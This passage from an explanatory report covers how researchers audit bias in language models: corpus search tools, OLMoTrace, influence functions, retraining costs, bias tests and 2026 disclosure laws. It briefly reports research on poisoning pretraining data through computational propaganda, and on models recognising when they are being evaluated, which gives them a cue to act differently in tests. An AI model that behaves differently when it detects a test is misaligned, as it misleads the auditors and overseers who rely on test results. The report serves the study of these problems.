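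Infini-gram can also count passages in which two words appear within a set distance of each other. A researcher can combine that count with the count for each word alone and the size of the corpus to calculate pointwise mutual information (PMI) for "immigrants" and "illegal" across an entire corpus in seconds.

Both tools match text rather than meaning, so they can't distinguish pages that use a phrase from pages that quote or discuss it. Their results also depend on the researcher's search terms, which can favour one side. A search for "undocumented immigrants" will find mostly left-leaning pages, and a search for "transgender" will miss a hostile column that writes only about "men in women's sports". Searching for several terms from each side reduces the problem, but the results still depend on who chose the terms.

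Researchers need each document's web address to sort word associations by outlet, and some corpora don't include it. The published version of The Pile labels each document by the component it came from, such as Common Crawl or Wikipedia, but not by website. A researcher can count how often "illegal" appears near "immigrants" in The Pile's web pages but can't look up which outlets published those pages.

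### Tracing an answer to its causes

Finding thousands of right-leaning pages that put "threat" near "transgender" wouldn't show that those pages caused a model to do the same. Three methods come closer to showing whether they did, but the resources they require differ greatly.

The tracing method that needs the least computation is OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built for the Olmo models. It finds long or unusual stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, and displays some of the matching documents within seconds. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat these documents as the cause of the answer.

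If an Olmo model writes "illegal immigrants crossing the southern border", OLMoTrace might display training documents with the same phrase, such as a Breitbart column, a Senate hearing and a news report quoting a sheriff. The corpus could contain thousands of others, so the model would probably still write the phrase if someone deleted the ones on display.

OLMoTrace can also find nothing when an association does come from the corpus. If a model makes most of the Muslim characters in its stories immigrants, the tendency may come from millions of sentences, none of which matches the stories' wording. This seriously limits the tool's use for demographic associations, which are usually patterns across many texts rather than copied phrases.

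Influence functions estimate how much a document contributed to an output even if the two share no words. They ask how the probability of an output q would change if a training document z counted slightly more:

influence(z, q) ≈ ∇ log p(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ log p(z)

The gradient, ∇, lists how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect a probability. If the changes that make the document more likely also make the output more likely, the influence is positive. H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the finished model, and its inverse corrects for some parameters being easier to move than others.

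*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied an approximation of influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential training passages tended to share a theme with the output, while in smaller ones they often just shared words. If demographic associations work the same way, a keyword search would miss many of the influential passages.

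The method needs a gradient for every document it considers. Doing this for a whole corpus would take about as much compute as training on it again, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the corpus. The method also estimates the effect of small changes to the training data, so it is unreliable for repetitive text. If 500 sites carry the same column about immigrants, removing one copy may change almost nothing, while removing all 500 could have a large effect. Brunet and colleagues' estimates closely matched the results of retraining, but they were for word embeddings, which are much simpler than a modern language model.

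The most direct way to test whether suspected pages caused an association is to retrain the model without them. As a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. On chips that sustain 400 trillion operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, that would take about 117,000 chip-hours and cost about $233,000.

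One run would not be enough, because removing all right-leaning outlets also removes their writing on taxes and football, and shrinking the corpus could change the model whatever the politics of the removed text. A fair test would need the full corpus, one version without right-leaning outlets, one without left-leaning outlets and one without an equal amount of randomly chosen text. Three runs of each, to measure chance variation, would cost about $2.8 million. A large company could easily afford that for a model of this size, but few university groups could, and the biggest models would cost far more.

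Repeating only the end of training, or training an existing model further on partisan text, takes far less compute than repeating the full training run, but researchers can't use either method to measure the effect of pages spread throughout the original training.

### Whose words are on a page

Auditors must decide which documents count as left-leaning and which as right-leaning, whichever method they use. Web pages carry text by third parties, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that such text can reach training corpora. A newspaper's page might contain a wire story, a politician's statement and readers' comments, and a rating of the newspaper's political leaning does not describe any of these well.

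Suppose an outlet's writers use "illegal immigrants" in 10% of their articles about immigration, and the phrase appears in the comments under 30% of those articles. If the two are unrelated, 37% of the pages, including comments, contain the phrase. An auditor who counted pages would report a rate nearly four times as high as the writers' own.

Tools that extract the main article from a page can remove many of the comments. But if the developer kept the comments in the training data, an audit of the model has to include them. The best option is to count associations in articles and comments and report them separately, though most published corpora store a page as one block of text, which makes the two hard to separate.

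Classifying each document by its content avoids relying on the outlet's rating, but switching classifiers can change the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents, as Ceron and colleagues' two versions showed.

### Testing the finished model

Most auditors test only the model's answers, which anyone with access to a chatbot can do, and don't examine the training corpus. The results depend heavily on how the tester asks the questions, as Debevc and colleagues found with the Political Compass Test. Using many wordings and reporting the spread of results would help, but the average would still depend on which wordings the tester includes.

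Ideally, the mix of test prompts would match what people type. According to Wan and colleagues, no company publishes detailed figures on how much people use its main model. Anthropic has published findings from a million consumer conversations, more than most companies offer, but outsiders would also need to know how often users ask about immigrants or transgender people, and in what words.

Outsiders can't easily separate the effects of pretraining and post-training in commercial chatbots, because companies with closed models rarely let them use the base model. A chatbot may also receive instructions that users can't see, so the same model could describe immigrants differently in two products. When Wan and colleagues scored AI companies, six of them, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had not explained how they number and retire versions of their models. Without that information, a researcher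 who repeats a test six months later may not know whether the model has changed.

A model can also score well because its training data included the test. Many bias tests, including BBQ, are freely available online and could easily end up in training data. None of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Claude Opus 4.6's 99.7% on BBQ might therefore reflect good judgement, training on similar questions or some memorization of the answers. Testers can avoid this problem by writing new questions, but only until those questions are published.

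Models can often recognise a test even when the questions are new. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline. Recognising a test doesn't mean a model will behave differently in it. But a question about which of two people committed a crime, with no evidence against either, is an obvious test of prejudice, and it gives a model trained to avoid stereotypes a cue to be careful that an ordinary request for a bedtime story doesn't.

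In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) compared three standard measures of gender and occupation bias, based on a model's short responses, with matching measures they built for longer, more realistic writing. The realistic tasks were writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users, and creating exercises for people learning English. The standard scores did not correlate significantly with the realistic ones. The model that scored as least biased on the standard test was also the least biased in realistic use no more often than would be expected by chance.

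This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a short test to choose a chatbot. Short tests can still be useful for studying transfer, because pretraining changes the probability of "she" after "the nurse said that" more directly than it changes a whole story. But a researcher who finds a corpus association in such a test hasn't shown that users will ever encounter it. Lum and colleagues studied only gender and occupation, so the gap could be larger or smaller for immigrants, Muslims or transgender people.

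### Disclosure laws in December 2026

Governments have begun to require some disclosure. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

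The Commission's template for the summary requires developers to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content, though small companies can list fewer. C4 draws on nearly 16 million domains, so its list would have about 1.6 million entries, enough to include Breitbart, VDARE and even Willison's blog. An auditor could match such a list against AllSides ratings to see which partisan outlets a developer had used.

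A developer's summary of its training data doesn't have to state how much text came from each site it lists, and it can give the size of the whole text corpus as a range as wide as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Two developers could publish identical lists of sites even if one had kept an outlet's immigration coverage and the other only its sports pages. The summary also doesn't include word counts, so readers can't use it to find associations between words and demographic groups.

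California's training data transparency law, AB 2013, requires only a "high-level summary" of the training data, not a searchable list of works. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, and any cleaning or filtering (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The law has applied since January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since 2022. It also covers companies that substantially modify someone else's model (Morrison Foerster, *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, 2026).

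OpenAI's summary groups its data into public internet material, licensed data, synthetic data, and data from users and human trainers. The first category does not distinguish the *Guardian* from Breitbart. Orr concludes that no one can judge from the statements published so far how a dataset might affect particular groups of people. Orr also argues that the reasons for including data matter more than a list of contents. That is fair if the aim is to hold a company responsible for its decisions, but an auditor with access to the text can measure word associations without knowing those reasons.

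xAI is challenging California's AB 2013 in court. It argues that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets, and that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. California replies that the required summaries are general, and that they help people compare systems and work out where biases might come from. But a summary detailed enough to be much help in tracing biases would probably also interest competitors.

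A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI, so the law remains in force. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that two AI policy groups and several researchers urged the court to uphold it, arguing that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad decision for xAI would undermine similar laws outside California.

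US federal rules on ideological neutrality instead work through government purchasing. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order's examples all concern progressive ideas, but the neutrality rule would also cover a deliberate slant to the right. One example is "transgenderism", a word that critics of transgender rights use more than supporters do.

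The order's use of the word "intentionally" excludes most of the word associations an audit would look for. If a model puts "illegal" near "immigrants" because the words appear together in its training data, nobody chose that association. Vendors can also show compliance by disclosing documents such as their instructions to the model or their own test results, and the order tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. An agency could ask a model for 1,000 stories about immigrants and count the words, but this would reveal only that the finished product has an association, not where it came from.
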